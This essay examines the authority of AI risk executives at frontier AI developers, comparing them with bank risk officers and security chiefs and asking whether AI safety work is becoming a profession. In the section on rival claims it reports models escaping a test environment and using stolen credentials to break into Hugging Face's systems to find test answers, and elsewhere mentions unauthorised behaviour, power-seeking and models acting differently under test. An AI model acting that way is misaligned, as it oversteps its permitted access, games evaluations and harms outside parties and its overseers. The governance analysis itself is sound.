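# AI Safety as a Profession Inside Companies, and the Authority of AI Risk Executives

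## What an AI risk executive is and what authority can mean

An AI risk executive is a senior employee, whatever their title, whose main duty is to judge and limit the harm that a company's AI systems could do. The role matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It is hardest there during deployment decisions, when the company decides whether to release a model, internally or to the public, and on what conditions. Such executives are new, and it is not yet clear whether their work will become a profession, meaning an occupation that controls a body of expert knowledge and has some say over who may practise and how. It is also unclear whether they could stop or delay a release that their employer wants.

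Suppose a developer has finished a model, and a rival will release a comparable one next week. The model has passed most of its tests. The AI risk executive has studied the tests it failed, thinks the model is unsafe, and asks for six more weeks before release. Everyone else involved in the decision wants to release it now.

In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, was calling for the industry to slow down at the time, so the case does not show what Jain could have done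 against his wishes.

### Who takes part, and what a delay costs them

Researchers train the model and run many of the tests on it, and a delay can tie up the computers and people they need for the next model. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

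When a release is delayed, product managers miss their launch dates, and they lose customers if a rival ships first. Security staff work under the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting a company's data and computer systems. They may welcome a delay because it gives them time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. Lawyers have more to fear from an unlawful release than from a late one. The chief executive is responsible for all of these concerns, and the board of directors must oversee the chief executive.

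Investors do not always punish caution. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares opened roughly 7% higher. One morning's trading is thin evidence, and Anthropic had not yet trained the model, so no customer went without a promised product. Caution also took people from other work, as Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down.

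A company can also use a rival's pace as a safety argument against waiting. Anthropic reasoned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened. The executive in the example may therefore have to answer both the claim that the model is safe enough and the claim that, even if the model is not, waiting would make the world less safe.

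### Two older posts

A chief risk officer (CRO) oversees all the risks a company takes, and banks have developed the post furthest. James Lam, who took the title in 1993 at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, is generally considered the first CRO, according to *Organizational responses to risk* (2009). Lam told Insurance Business that when he asked his boss what to print on his business card, his boss let him choose. He modelled the title on "chief information officer", the executive who tied together a company's technologies.

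Banks adopted the title of chief risk officer (CRO) faster than they gave CROs power. According to American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence*, in about 1997 only five of the 25 largest commercial banking companies had a top executive responsible for every kind of risk. By the end of 2006, 19 had a CRO. In the 1990s the title often meant little, and dealmakers treated the early CROs as obstacles and often ignored their advice.

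Citicorp created the first chief information security officer (CISO) post after a 1994 theft from its subsidiary, Citibank. Criminals moved about $10 million out of accounts, and the bank recovered all but $400,000, according to *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023), an obituary from the cybersecurity professional body ISC2. Citicorp's board told its chief executive to hire someone who would prevent a repeat, and Steve Katz took the job in 1995. In SecurityWeek's interview series *CISO Conversations*, Katz said he would have preferred the title "Chief Information Risk Officer" because he regarded security as a tool for managing business risk.

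These are the closest comparisons because both officers must restrain colleagues who bring in revenue, while bringing in none themselves. Both are blamed for visible failures but get little credit for preventing losses. Eugene Ludwig, a former head of the US regulator of national banks, told American Banker that a CRO is "always proving a negative", like a goalkeeper who will let some balls through and whose job is not to score. An AI risk executive has the same problem, because if the company delays a model's release by six weeks and no harm follows, nobody can tell whether the delay was necessary.

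The comparisons are weaker on measurement. Banks measure their losses in money and have long records of them. By 2007 they could compare business lines by economic capital, a common measure for different kinds of risk, and tie managers' bonuses to it. AI developers have no such record for the harms they fear most. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe. It also treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better techniques may later reveal more capabilities. Anthropic conceded that it could not yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold.

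Most of this is tail risk, the risk of rare and very large losses, and banks are a poor model for managing it. Ludwig called tail risk the weakest part of risk management in 2007, when mortgage losses were already mounting at banks that had chief risk officers.

The harm also falls on different people. A bad loan first hurts the bank's shareholders, although a big enough failure spreads well beyond them, and Citicorp stood to lose its own clients. If a model helped someone build a weapon, the victims would mostly be strangers to the company. So a chief executive who cares only about profit has less reason to listen to an AI risk executive than to a CRO. Banks also have a supervisor, a public authority that examines them and can order changes. California and the European Union now legally require frontier developers to set out how they manage severe risks, but no authority yet examines them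 as routinely as supervisors examine banks.

### Five grades of authority

An executive with the power of *advice* can state a view, and the chief executive can ignore it. In the example, the risk executive writes a memo, the chief executive reads it, and the company still releases the model next week. If harm follows, the memo is evidence that the company knew of the danger.

*Escalation to the board* adds the right to take an objection past the chief executive to the directors. Katz told a story, which SecurityWeek cautioned may be apocryphal, about a chief information officer who threatened to fire him for opposing a new system. Katz replied that his boss could do so, but only after Katz had spoken to the board. In the example, the directors would hear both sides and could stop the release. If they do nothing, it goes ahead, so the right is little use when the launch is a week away and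 the board doesn't meet until next month.

Under *joint approval*, the release needs the consent of both the executive and the chief executive. Anthropic's policy, for instance, leaves the final determination to the chief executive together with its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. The executive in the example no longer has to persuade anyone, because withholding consent is enough to block the release. Since a deployment decision includes its conditions, the two would probably bargain, and might settle on a release to a small group of vetted customers, or on two weeks of further work instead of six. If they cannot agree, the outcome depends on whether the rules let someone break the tie.

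A veto is the power to stop a decision that others want to take. With a *veto that a superior can overrule*, the executive can stop a release alone, and it stays stopped until the chief executive or the board reverses the order. The model may still go out the next week, but the chief executive must first overrule, on the record, the person whose job is to judge the danger. If that person could only advise, the chief executive could simply carry on. OpenAI has set a similar default for staff who monitor training. When an alarm points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. Otherwise, the company expects them to pause the activity.

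A *final veto* is one that nobody inside the company can reverse. The company can't release the model until the executive is convinced, even if a rival releases first. Companies have legitimate reasons to hesitate before giving one employee this much power, since the executive may be wrong and may hold back a useful product. At OpenAI, the closest equivalent belongs to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has the authority to delay or halt a model release. Anyone who can dismiss the executive or change the rule can still get around a final veto.

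### Influence, reporting lines and the three lines model

The five grades describe formal authority, the powers a company's rules give an executive. Influence is the ability to change a decision without using those powers. Kevin Blakely, a former CRO of the bank KeyCorp, told American Banker that the best risk managers have the authority to say no but rarely need it, because they use data to lead risk-takers to the right decision. He also described the opposite case, in which the chief executive overrules or undercuts the CRO.

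An executive's authority is hard to observe from outside, because an unused veto could mean either that everyone heeds the executive or that the executive is afraid to use it. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), declined to say whether it had ever halted a release (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Even if he had said it never had, both explanations would still be possible.

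Much of an executive's influence depends on the reporting line, meaning the person or body that the executive answers to and that sets their pay, budget and tenure. Katz objected to the common practice of having the CISO answer to the chief information officer. The chief information officer's job is to bring in new systems, which often weakens security somewhat, and a CISO who resists is opposing the person who can fire them. Katz wanted the CISO to answer to the CRO or the chief executive. An AI risk executive who answers to the head of product would have the same problem.

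The three lines model is a standard way of arranging such duties. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described how an AI company could apply it. Researchers and product developers form the first line and manage the risks of what they build. Risk managers and compliance lawyers form the second line, which helps the first but also monitors and challenges it. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. Without the auditors, the board's outside directors, who work part-time, would depend on what executives tell them. Schuett put a CRO at the head of risk management, reporting to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

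In the three lines of defense model, an AI risk executive belongs in the second line. An executive who must approve a release also shares in the decision, which gives the auditors more to check. Critics of the model fear that when several people share responsibility, no one will take it, and that risk managers may see only what the builders choose to show them. Schuett still thought the model worth adopting, but found no good study of whether it reduces risk.

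### Four views of the role

Schuett's proposal fits the view that a separate office restrains the company. People whose standing depends on shipping a product are poor judges of whether it should ship, so someone else should make that judgement and be accountable for it.

Others would leave safety with the builders, who know the system, and the chief executive, who controls the money. Blakely himself warned against letting managers hand their responsibility for risk back to the risk officer. James Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, filled in as CRO after the previous one retired at the end of 2006, and in late 2007 the bank had a good reputation for controlling its risks. The same disagreement arose in August 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research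 leaders for each area of risk reported to Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives the case for each arrangement: outsiders can hold a named team to account, but a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and not acted on.

Sceptics say such offices are mostly "symbolic compliance", meaning that a company adopts an office or rule that signals obedience to law or public expectation but carries on as before. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said OpenAI's safety commitments might matter a great deal but might also be just "words on paper". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve have provisions on accountability, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment.

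The remaining view is that the role has only the authority outsiders give it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in 2025, so the company can no longer treat his committee as purely internal. Anthropic wrote that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers.

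A person could hold more than one of these views, but they lead to different expectations on several points:

- Whether companies with a risk executive take less risk than similar companies without one. Sceptics expect little difference outside the paperwork.
- Whether distance from the builders makes a risk office independent or merely ill-informed.
- Whether an executive who answers to the board can stop more than one who answers to the chief executive.
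- Whether anyone has used these powers against a chief executive's wishes, and who prevailed.
- What happens afterwards to executives who refuse, and whether they keep their posts and budgets.
- Whether the role keeps its power where no law or regulator stands behind it.
- Whether the occupation gains a jurisdiction, the sociologist Andrew Abbott's term for a recognised claim to a kind of work, which could give its members standards and allies beyond a single employer.

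## Whether AI safety work is becoming a profession

If an AI risk executive refuses to approve a release, the chief executive can look for a more willing replacement. One would be harder to find if everyone qualified for the post belonged to a profession whose rules forbade approving that release. As of December 2026, AI safety has no such profession. The people who run companies' AI governance programmes have courses, exams and an association, but employers can hire whomever they like. Researchers who test the most capable models have scarcer skills and much higher pay, but no professional body examines them or could bar them from practising.

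### How occupations become professions

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, the sociologist Harold Wilensky (1964) examined the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. People begin to do the work full-time, then set up training for it and form an association. The association wins a licensing law that keeps unqualified people out of the work, and adopts a formal code of ethics. Wilensky thought these outward signs mattered less than expertise free from outside direction and an ideal of service.

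Magali Larson, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), interpreted the same events as an attempt to control a market. An occupation standardises its training so that customers can recognise a qualified practitioner, then persuades the state to exclude everyone else in return for a promise of quality and public service. Sociologists call this exclusion "closure". If AI safety were becoming a profession in Larson's sense, employers would be losing the freedom to hire people without the standard training.

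Eliot Freidson, in *Professionalism* (2001), emphasized who controls the work. Customers control it in a market, managers in a bureaucracy, and practitioners in a profession, where they decide what the work is for as well as how to do it. For AI safety to meet that standard, safety staff would have to decide for themselves how much testing is enough.

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott described occupations competing for jurisdiction in the workplace, in public opinion and in law, a contest he thought was missed by studying one occupation at a time. He divided expert work into diagnosing a problem, reasoning about it and prescribing a treatment, and an occupation may win control of only part of this work. If an AI risk executive diagnoses a model as dangerous but the chief executive decides what to do about it, the risk executive has something close to what Abbott called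 an advisory jurisdiction.

These theorists mostly had doctors and lawyers in mind, many of whom worked for themselves. AI safety staff work for organisations, so later research on employers fits them better. Julia Evetts distinguished the professionalism practitioners build themselves from the professionalism managers impose on them. In *Professions and organizations*, Muzio and Kirkpatrick (2011) asked how far large organisations create new forms of professionalism and use them for their own purposes. In *Towards corporate professionalization*, Muzio, Hodgson and colleagues reported that management consultants, project managers and executive headhunters had all tried to professionalise, although scholars generally assumed such occupations could not or would not.

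Employers can influence whether an occupation becomes a profession, as they did in British management consulting. *Organizational dominance and the rise of corporate professionalism* (Kirkpatrick, Muzio and colleagues, 2023) follows two consulting associations from 1956 to 2007, using about 4,000 pages of archives, press reports and ten interviews. Four firms that earned three-quarters of the industry's fees had founded one of the associations. Both associations at first hoped to make consulting a profession something like law or medicine, but they gave up that goal as the large firms' priorities changed.

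Management consultants ended with what Kirkpatrick and his co-authors call corporate professionalism. Companies as well as individuals can join the association, and employers help to write the credentials, which certify that someone can do particular tasks. People can do the work without being members. In *Failed Professionalization and Management Consultancy's Image Problem*, Muzio, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2024) attribute the failure of the original attempt to professionalize to a loss of support, above all from the large firms. If AI safety goes the same way, its staff will get certificates and perhaps a respected title, on terms that suit their employers.

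### Governance staff and safety researchers

"AI safety jobs" span several occupations, though people often speak of them as one. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) read 79 job advertisements from 2020 to 2022, interviewed 14 practitioners and identified seven occupations, including engineers, data scientists, managers and policy analysts. The division that matters most for professional power is between AI governance staff and technical safety researchers.

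Governance staff track the AI systems a company uses, check them against laws and company policy, and document the results. Many work at banks, hospitals and other companies that buy AI instead of building it. Technical safety researchers run experiments to find out what a model can do, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, and how to make it act as its developers intend. An AI risk executive at a frontier developer depends on both groups, but only the researchers could explain what a failed test means.

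Demand for governance staff is growing from a low base. Onrec's *Indeed data shows responsible AI roles are on the rise* reports that 0.9% of AI-related job advertisements mentioned "responsible AI" in 2025, averaged over 22 countries, up from almost none in 2019. The share was highest in the Netherlands, at 1.7%. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, found more interest in a survey from spring 2024: 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, and only 10 of 671 expected to need no more staff for it within a year. The IAPP, which ran the survey, began as an association for privacy staff and also sells training in AI governance, so its respondents probably cared more about the subject than most companies did.

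Much of this work is still an extra duty for people with other jobs. In a later IAPP survey, summarized in Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, 36% of respondents had AI responsibilities, and 98% of those also worked on privacy. Some of this overlap is to be expected, because the IAPP's own community includes many privacy staff. Even so, a large part of AI governance is not yet full-time work, the first step in Wilensky's sequence.

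Technical researchers have worked full-time on AI safety for some time. Perhaps 600 people did so in 2025 at organisations known for this work. The true figure is certainly higher, because many university and company researchers do such work under other names.

The two groups also differ in pay. Kanthasamy and Jones surveyed more than 1,600 people in early 2025 for *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. The median salary was $151,800 for people who worked only on AI governance and $169,700 for those who combined it with privacy. Technical governance roles in technology companies paid a median of $221,000. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) listed a range of $350,000 to $500,000. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness, the executive in charge of its work on severe risks. Location explains part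 of the gap, since the survey covered more than 60 countries and the Anthropic post is in San Francisco.

### Courses, certificates and associations

The best-known certificate for governance staff is the IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). Candidates answer 100 questions in two and three-quarter hours, and the IAPP scores 85 of them. More than 4,000 people signed up in the first month, according to the *AI Governance Certifications Guide* from Glacis, a vendor in the field. Training Camp, an exam-preparation company, notes that candidates need no earlier qualification. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, offers one certificate in auditing AI and another in managing AI security, but admits only people who already hold an established credential in audit or security.

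Kanthasamy and Jones found that people with an IAPP certificate earned more than those without one, and those with several earned even more. They warn against reading this as cause and effect. People in senior jobs can more easily get an employer to pay for exams, and the IAPP has an interest in the result.

Companies can themselves be certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks that the company has procedures for handling AI risks and follows them, but does not determine whether a given model is safe. The certificate belongs to the company, which keeps it even if an employee resigns over a release.

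*Professional Licensure Organizational Behavior and the Public Interest*, an older analysis of medicine and related professions, traces a profession's autonomy to control over the state licence, the association's certificate and the accreditation of courses. AI governance staff have a certificate but no licence, and employers can ignore the certificate when they hire.

Technical researchers have even less of this apparatus. Most newcomers enter through fellowships, which are short periods of funded research under an experienced mentor. Two thousand or more people may complete one in 2026. Some programmes take fewer than 3% of applicants, so they filter people much as a professional school would. But fellowships have no common syllabus or final exam, and Anthropic has told applicants for this kind of research that they need no formal certifications or educational credentials.

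By Larson's test, neither group has closed its market. Freidson's test gives a more mixed result. Researchers at frontier developers have considerable freedom to choose their methods, but the companies set, and can change, the thresholds at which a model counts as too dangerous to release.

The pattern in governance looks most like corporate professionalism. The IAPP (2026) calls itself the world's largest association of privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility professionals. Its new directors for 2026 came from an education-technology company, a law firm and OpenAI, and its chair came from the software company Workday. Lawyers' associations also elect people who work for large firms, so this alone doesn't show that employers control the IAPP. But without the kind of licensing law that usually supports a lawyers' association, the IAPP would have little to rely on if large employers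 lost interest in its certificates.

### Who else claims the work

No occupation has won what Abbott calls jurisdiction over AI governance. When Sentinella and colleagues asked which department had the main responsibility for it, privacy and legal departments led with 22% each, followed by IT with 17%, data governance with 10%, ethics and compliance with 6% and security with 5%.

Privacy staff claim to know how to assess a system's effects on people before launch, and many companies have added questions about AI to their existing privacy forms. Where the privacy department led this work, 67% of respondents felt confident that they could comply with the European Union's AI Act. That figure doesn't measure actual compliance, and a form designed for personal data does little to show whether a model could assist a weapons programme.

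Lawyers hold a professional licence and know what the law requires and what a court might later ask to see. But the law on the most severe AI risks is new, and there is little of it.

Security staff claim to know how an attacker would break or steal a system. AI has given them new attacks to defend against, such as instructions hidden in a document that a model will read. Pave, which collects pay data, found that security operations roles had become 71% more common in its data, with similar accelerations in data governance and internal audit in late 2025.

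Internal auditors are skilled at checking whether a company did what it said it would, and the three lines model gives them independence. They can do this work without claiming to understand AI models. Machine-learning engineers argue that only someone who can build and run a model can tell a dangerous ability from a badly designed test. They are probably right, but they often work for the team that wants to release the model.

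Safety engineers, who study accidents in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, have a rival claim to AI safety work. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that AI is so new that safety needs reinventing. They argue that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because the danger lies in how parts, people and incentives interact. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. But it worked differently in the MAX, in ways pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A company may make the same mistake with an AI model that passes its tests in isolation. Kroll and colleagues recommend dedicated senior posts for safety staff, though they are dismissive of the speculative catastrophes that concern many researchers at frontier developers.

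*Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), written from a school of social work, argues that social workers should hold decision-making roles over AI because AI products now reach people in crisis and families on benefits.

The contest affects how companies respond to incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. A security officer could call this an intrusion and ask for stronger containment. A safety researcher could call it misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its developers did not intend, and ask for changes in training. A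 safety engineer might ask why Hugging Face detected the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Each view leads to a different remedy and puts a different person in charge. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it, much as a security officer would have advised.

### Whether anyone knows enough to certify

A certificate in AI safety implies that examiners know what makes an AI system safe, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts that anyone does. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

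Researchers disagree about what AI safety includes, and anyone setting a professional exam would have to settle that first. One simple definition covers all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) presents evidence that many people in the field would accept this definition but in practice treat some research on AI's harms as marginal or as not safety research at all.

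Frontier AI also lacks relevant standards. Car makers have ISO 26262 for the safety of electronic systems, and regulations from 1992 have required operators of offshore oil installations in Britain to produce safety cases, structured arguments that an installation is safe enough to run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes the gap in standards for frontier AI and expresses hope that voluntary commitments and policy research will help fill it.

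Older professions, however, formed before their knowledge was settled. Britain set up its register of qualified doctors in 1858, before most doctors accepted that germs cause disease. Registration showed that a doctor had trained in the methods accepted at the time, even if those methods were wrong, and answered to other doctors for their conduct. A professional body for AI safety could require members to report every failed test, to state what a test cannot detect, and to refuse to sign a claim they had not checked. It could enforce these rules before anyone has solved alignment. The lack of settled knowledge is a much better argument against certifying models as safe than against setting rules for the people who assess them.

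Wilensky considered his argument about knowledge the most original part of his earlier article, though readers mostly overlooked it. Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that an occupation has the best claim to authority when its knowledge is neither so vague that laypeople share it nor so narrow that it is "easily programmed". That knowledge should come partly from books and partly from supervised practice. Technical safety research fits this description rather well, since people learn it by working beside someone experienced. AI governance fits less well, because a newcomer can learn enough for a multiple-choice exam in a short course, and other departments can learn it too.

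### Whether AI will do the work

Far more work can be "easily programmed" in 2026 than in 1980. Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Nolan. Safety researchers write code to build and run tests, and governance staff spend much of their time comparing documents with rules, so both have reason to expect AI to take over a good part of their work.

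The loss of junior work may matter most. Lovett (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* that people need expertise to check an AI system's output, and that they usually build it by doing simpler tasks early in their careers. Each company saves money by giving those tasks to AI and hiring experts whom other companies trained. Lovett predicts that if every company does this, the supply of experts will run down. In an experiment he cites, people did better on a skill-building task with AI help, but the advantage did not carry over when they later worked without it.

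Lovett thinks the danger is greatest in fields without strong professional licensing, where no institution can make employers share the cost of training. AI safety is such a field, and it already has too few senior researchers to supervise the juniors who want to enter.

If AI systems became reliable enough to evaluate one another, a company would need far fewer safety researchers. Someone would still have to decide whether to trust those evaluations, especially if the same company had built both systems. A profession could survive as a smaller group of people who check the evidence and take personal responsibility for the conclusions, since a model can't be held accountable by losing a professional licence. But a small group that relies on its employer's AI systems for most of its evidence would have trouble contradicting that employer.

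### What a profession would change for someone who refuses

An executive who wants six more weeks of testing can currently rely only on a personal opinion and whatever powers the company has granted. A profession could add three things.

The first is a code that executives can cite. If a written rule forbids approving a model with unexplained test failures, an executive can point to it instead of asking colleagues to trust their judgement. Directors, and later a court, can compare the rule with what the chief executive wanted.

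A profession also gives an executive peers who would refuse the same act. A company gains little by dismissing an executive who refuses if every qualified successor has to follow the same rule.

Finally, members can lose their licence. Suppose dismissal would cost the executive a year's pay while they looked for another job, and losing the licence would cost twenty years' pay. If approving the model carried even a one-in-ten chance of losing the licence, the expected loss would be two years' pay, twice the cost of dismissal. The chief executive would then know that refusing was the safer choice for the safety executive.

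All this depends on closure, because a company that may give the post to someone outside the profession can avoid the code, the peers and the licence together. A code can also fail if professionals become less committed to it. Wilensky concluded that working in a bureaucracy weakens the ideal of service more than it threatens experts' autonomy. An AI safety team might keep full control over its methods and still come to share its employer's view of how much risk is acceptable.

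Scarce skills give safety researchers some of the protection that a profession would. A researcher whom several companies would hire can refuse an order or resign with less risk to their career. But the company can still release the model, and the researcher's next employer is likely to be a rival under the same competitive pressure. Equity weakens this protection, because an employee who owns part of the company loses money if a delay lowers its value.

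### Security, a profession without a licence

Information security has acquired some features of a profession without closure. Its best-known certificate, ISC2's CISSP, requires several years of experience and an exam. Holders must follow a code that puts protecting society above serving an employer when the two conflict. ISC2 can withdraw the certificate from someone who breaks the code.

Governments gave such certificates some force by asking for them. The US defence department lists the credentials that qualify people for its cybersecurity posts, though Training Camp notes that the AIGP is not among them. ISACA has announced that it will run the certification side of a US programme that checks the security of defence contractors. An association for AI safety could seek a similar role, which would be easier to win than a licensing law.

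The certificates brought jobs and standing to security staff, but little power to refuse. Private companies can still employ a CISO without a certificate, and a CISO who loses the CISSP can keep working if the employer doesn't mind. Katz described a confrontation with a chief information officer in which he was protected by his access to the board, not by membership of a profession.

Trust and safety staff, who deal with abuse and fraud on online platforms, had even less protection. According to Yoo and colleagues, the trust and safety field got an association and a journal only in recent years, and several companies dissolved or sharply cut their trust and safety and AI ethics teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

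### A profession set up by law

In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) suggest that legislation should require a registered professional, called an AI Architect, to sign off certain AI systems at set points in development and use. A regulator would decide who qualifies, set rules of conduct and discipline members, and a court could strike off the worst offenders. People harmed by a system could sue the professional for negligence, and insurance would pay the damages.

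The proposal would place duties to the public above duties to the employer, as the rules for solicitors in England and Wales already do, including for those who work in-house. An AI Architect dismissed for doing their duty could claim wrongful dismissal. The three computer scientists contrast this with today's AI ethics leads, whose employers can change the guidelines or abolish the post.

They support the idea with a count of Ireland's 229 regulated professions, 69 of which require insurance against claims. All 69 deal with people's health, safety or rights, which AI can also affect. This is a fair argument for regulating someone, but it doesn't show that an AI Architect would know enough to sign off on a model. Insurers might also refuse to cover a person who approves a model whose failure could harm thousands. Compensation for dismissal would come long after the company had released the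 model, unless the law banned release without a signature.

The boundary of such a profession is hard to draw, as Canada has found with software engineering. Every province and territory reserves the title of software engineer, but each regulates the work in its own way. Engineers Canada, the regulators' national body, has found the work hard to regulate because it overlaps with ordinary software development. AI safety overlaps with ordinary machine learning at least as much. NiFhaolain and colleagues would first require a signature for government purchases, where the state can demand one as a customer, and extend the requirement later.

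### "Pacing the Frontier"

Members of a profession feel some loyalty to one another and to the public, whoever employs them. The best evidence of this in AI is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of competing AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It said the world lacked the tools to slow frontier AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to create them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later. According to Nolan, the signers include Pachocki, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientist of Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

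The signers worked for rival companies but described the same danger and proposed the same remedy. Their reasoning also resembles the case for a profession. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI's leading figures that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to rivals. A single employee who refuses to approve a release faces the same problem, and a rule that binds everyone would solve it in both cases.

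The statement is weak evidence, though, that its signers would go against their employers. It did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so their staff took little risk by signing. The signers did not promise to refuse any particular task, and they were AI company employees in general, not safety specialists with common training.

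Some signers still withheld their names, which an executive who refuses to approve a release cannot do. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day of publication, and 267 of its 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. They may have worked for companies that had not endorsed the statement, or simply disliked publicity.

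## A separate risk office or responsibility left with the builders

Without a profession behind them, AI risk executives have only the authority their employers give them, which depends partly on how a company divides the work. A company can set up a separate office to check the people who build its models, or it can leave responsibility for risk with those people and the chief executive above them. It can combine much of the two designs, but it has to choose between them when the builders want to release a model and the overseers object.

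### The case for a separate office

The argument for a separate office is that even honest builders can be biased. Researchers often run the safety tests on models they developed themselves, and Schuett (2023) warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that they may play down a worrying result without realising it. The same bias can weaken a company's promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all committed to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for what a model could do. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who apply that rule have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate.

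The office needs its own staff because a review that relies on the builders' tests adds little. Suppose the builders miss one dangerous model in ten. If a risk office runs its own tests and also misses one in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous model in a hundred gets past both. If the office only reads the builders' results, it will miss mostly the same models they do. The office also needs a budget that the builders can't cut, and a way to reach the board when the chief executive won't listen.

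### Who would fill the three lines

Schuett's version of the three lines model allows for a separate risk office but leaves responsibility for risk with the builders. In the first line, that responsibility starts with the research lead on a single project or the manager of a single product. It extends through middle managers to the executive in charge of research or product development. These people are closest to the system, so they are best placed to catch its faults, such as a filter that lets harmful requests through.

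The second line, which the CRO leads, should catch risks that no team is responsible for and risks that two teams each assume the other is handling.

Internal auditors, in the third line, look for practices that seem sound but do not work. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a model is below the danger threshold, and an auditor might then report that the test behind this claim could not have detected the danger.

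Schuett would generally not give second-line duties to a company's existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see risk management as their job. This may be a mistake at a frontier developer, where few other people can explain a failed test. A chief risk officer hired from a bank would be independent of the researchers but might not know enough to contradict them. Banks have had this problem too. Schuett cites a 2015 critique by Arndorfer and Minto, who argued that second-line staff often lacked the skills to challenge the first line, and were so close to profit-seeking colleagues that they could adopt those colleagues' appetite for risk.

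The model is nevertheless popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The little evidence on whether it works covers only the third line. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The survey measured perceptions, however, and managers have reason to feel reassured after an audit.

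### What internal auditors would do

Schuett proposes that internal auditors at a frontier developer ask why the company tests for some dangerous abilities and not others. They would sit in on discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also hire outsiders to try to breach the company's security. They would attend meetings, interview people and read documents to find out whether staff follow the company's safety framework or treat it as a formality.

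Auditors could also receive warnings from staff. In Schuett's hypothetical example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, but a research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who could take the matter to the board while keeping dangerous details inside the company.

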